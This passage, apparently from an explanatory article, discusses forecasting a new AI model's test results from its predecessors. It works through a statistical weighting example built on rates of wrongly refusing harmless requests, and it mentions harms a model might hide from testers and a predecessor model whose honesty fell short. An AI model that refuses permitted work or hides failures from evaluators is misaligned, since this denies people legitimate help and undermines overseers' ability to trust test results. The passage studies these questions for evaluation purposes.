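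Enough forecasts would let the developer calculate a weight. Suppose an earlier model wrongly refused 1% of harmless requests in 3,000 tests. Chance alone gives that figure a standard error of about 0.18 percentage points. Suppose also that, over many past releases, the true rate typically changed by 0.55 points from one model to the next. The weight is then the share of the total variance that comes from chance:

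α = 0.18² / (0.18² + 0.55²) ≈ 0.1.

The 3,000 tests on the old model give about as much evidence about the new model as 300 tests on it would. Testing the old model ten times as much would raise that only to about 325, because more tests on one model don't show how much the next will differ from it. The developer can make the old tests more informative by learning to predict the changes between models, so that the unexplained part is smaller than 0.55 points.

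Chan doesn't report any trials of prediction evaluations. The correlations between small and large models in GENIES suggest that some forecasts would succeed, but Clymer and colleagues calculated them after testing all the models. The record would also need to include cancelled models such as GPT-6.1 Astra, because a forecast of its honesty based on GPT-6 Astra's would presumably have been too favourable.

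Chan acknowledges that a doubtful developer could run more tests on the new model instead of relying on a forecast. For harms that can safely happen in a laboratory, that is often the better use of the money. Forecasts are more valuable for harms that testers can't let happen or that a model might hide, but forecasts of those harms are also the hardest to score. If nine models never give instructions for a nerve agent, a forecast that the tenth won't either will probably come true in testing, but the developer will learn almost nothing from it about how much rare failures vary between models. The developer has to work out how much weight to give such forecasts from common failures, such as refusing harmless requests, and then argue that rare and dangerous failures carry over from model to model just as reliably.
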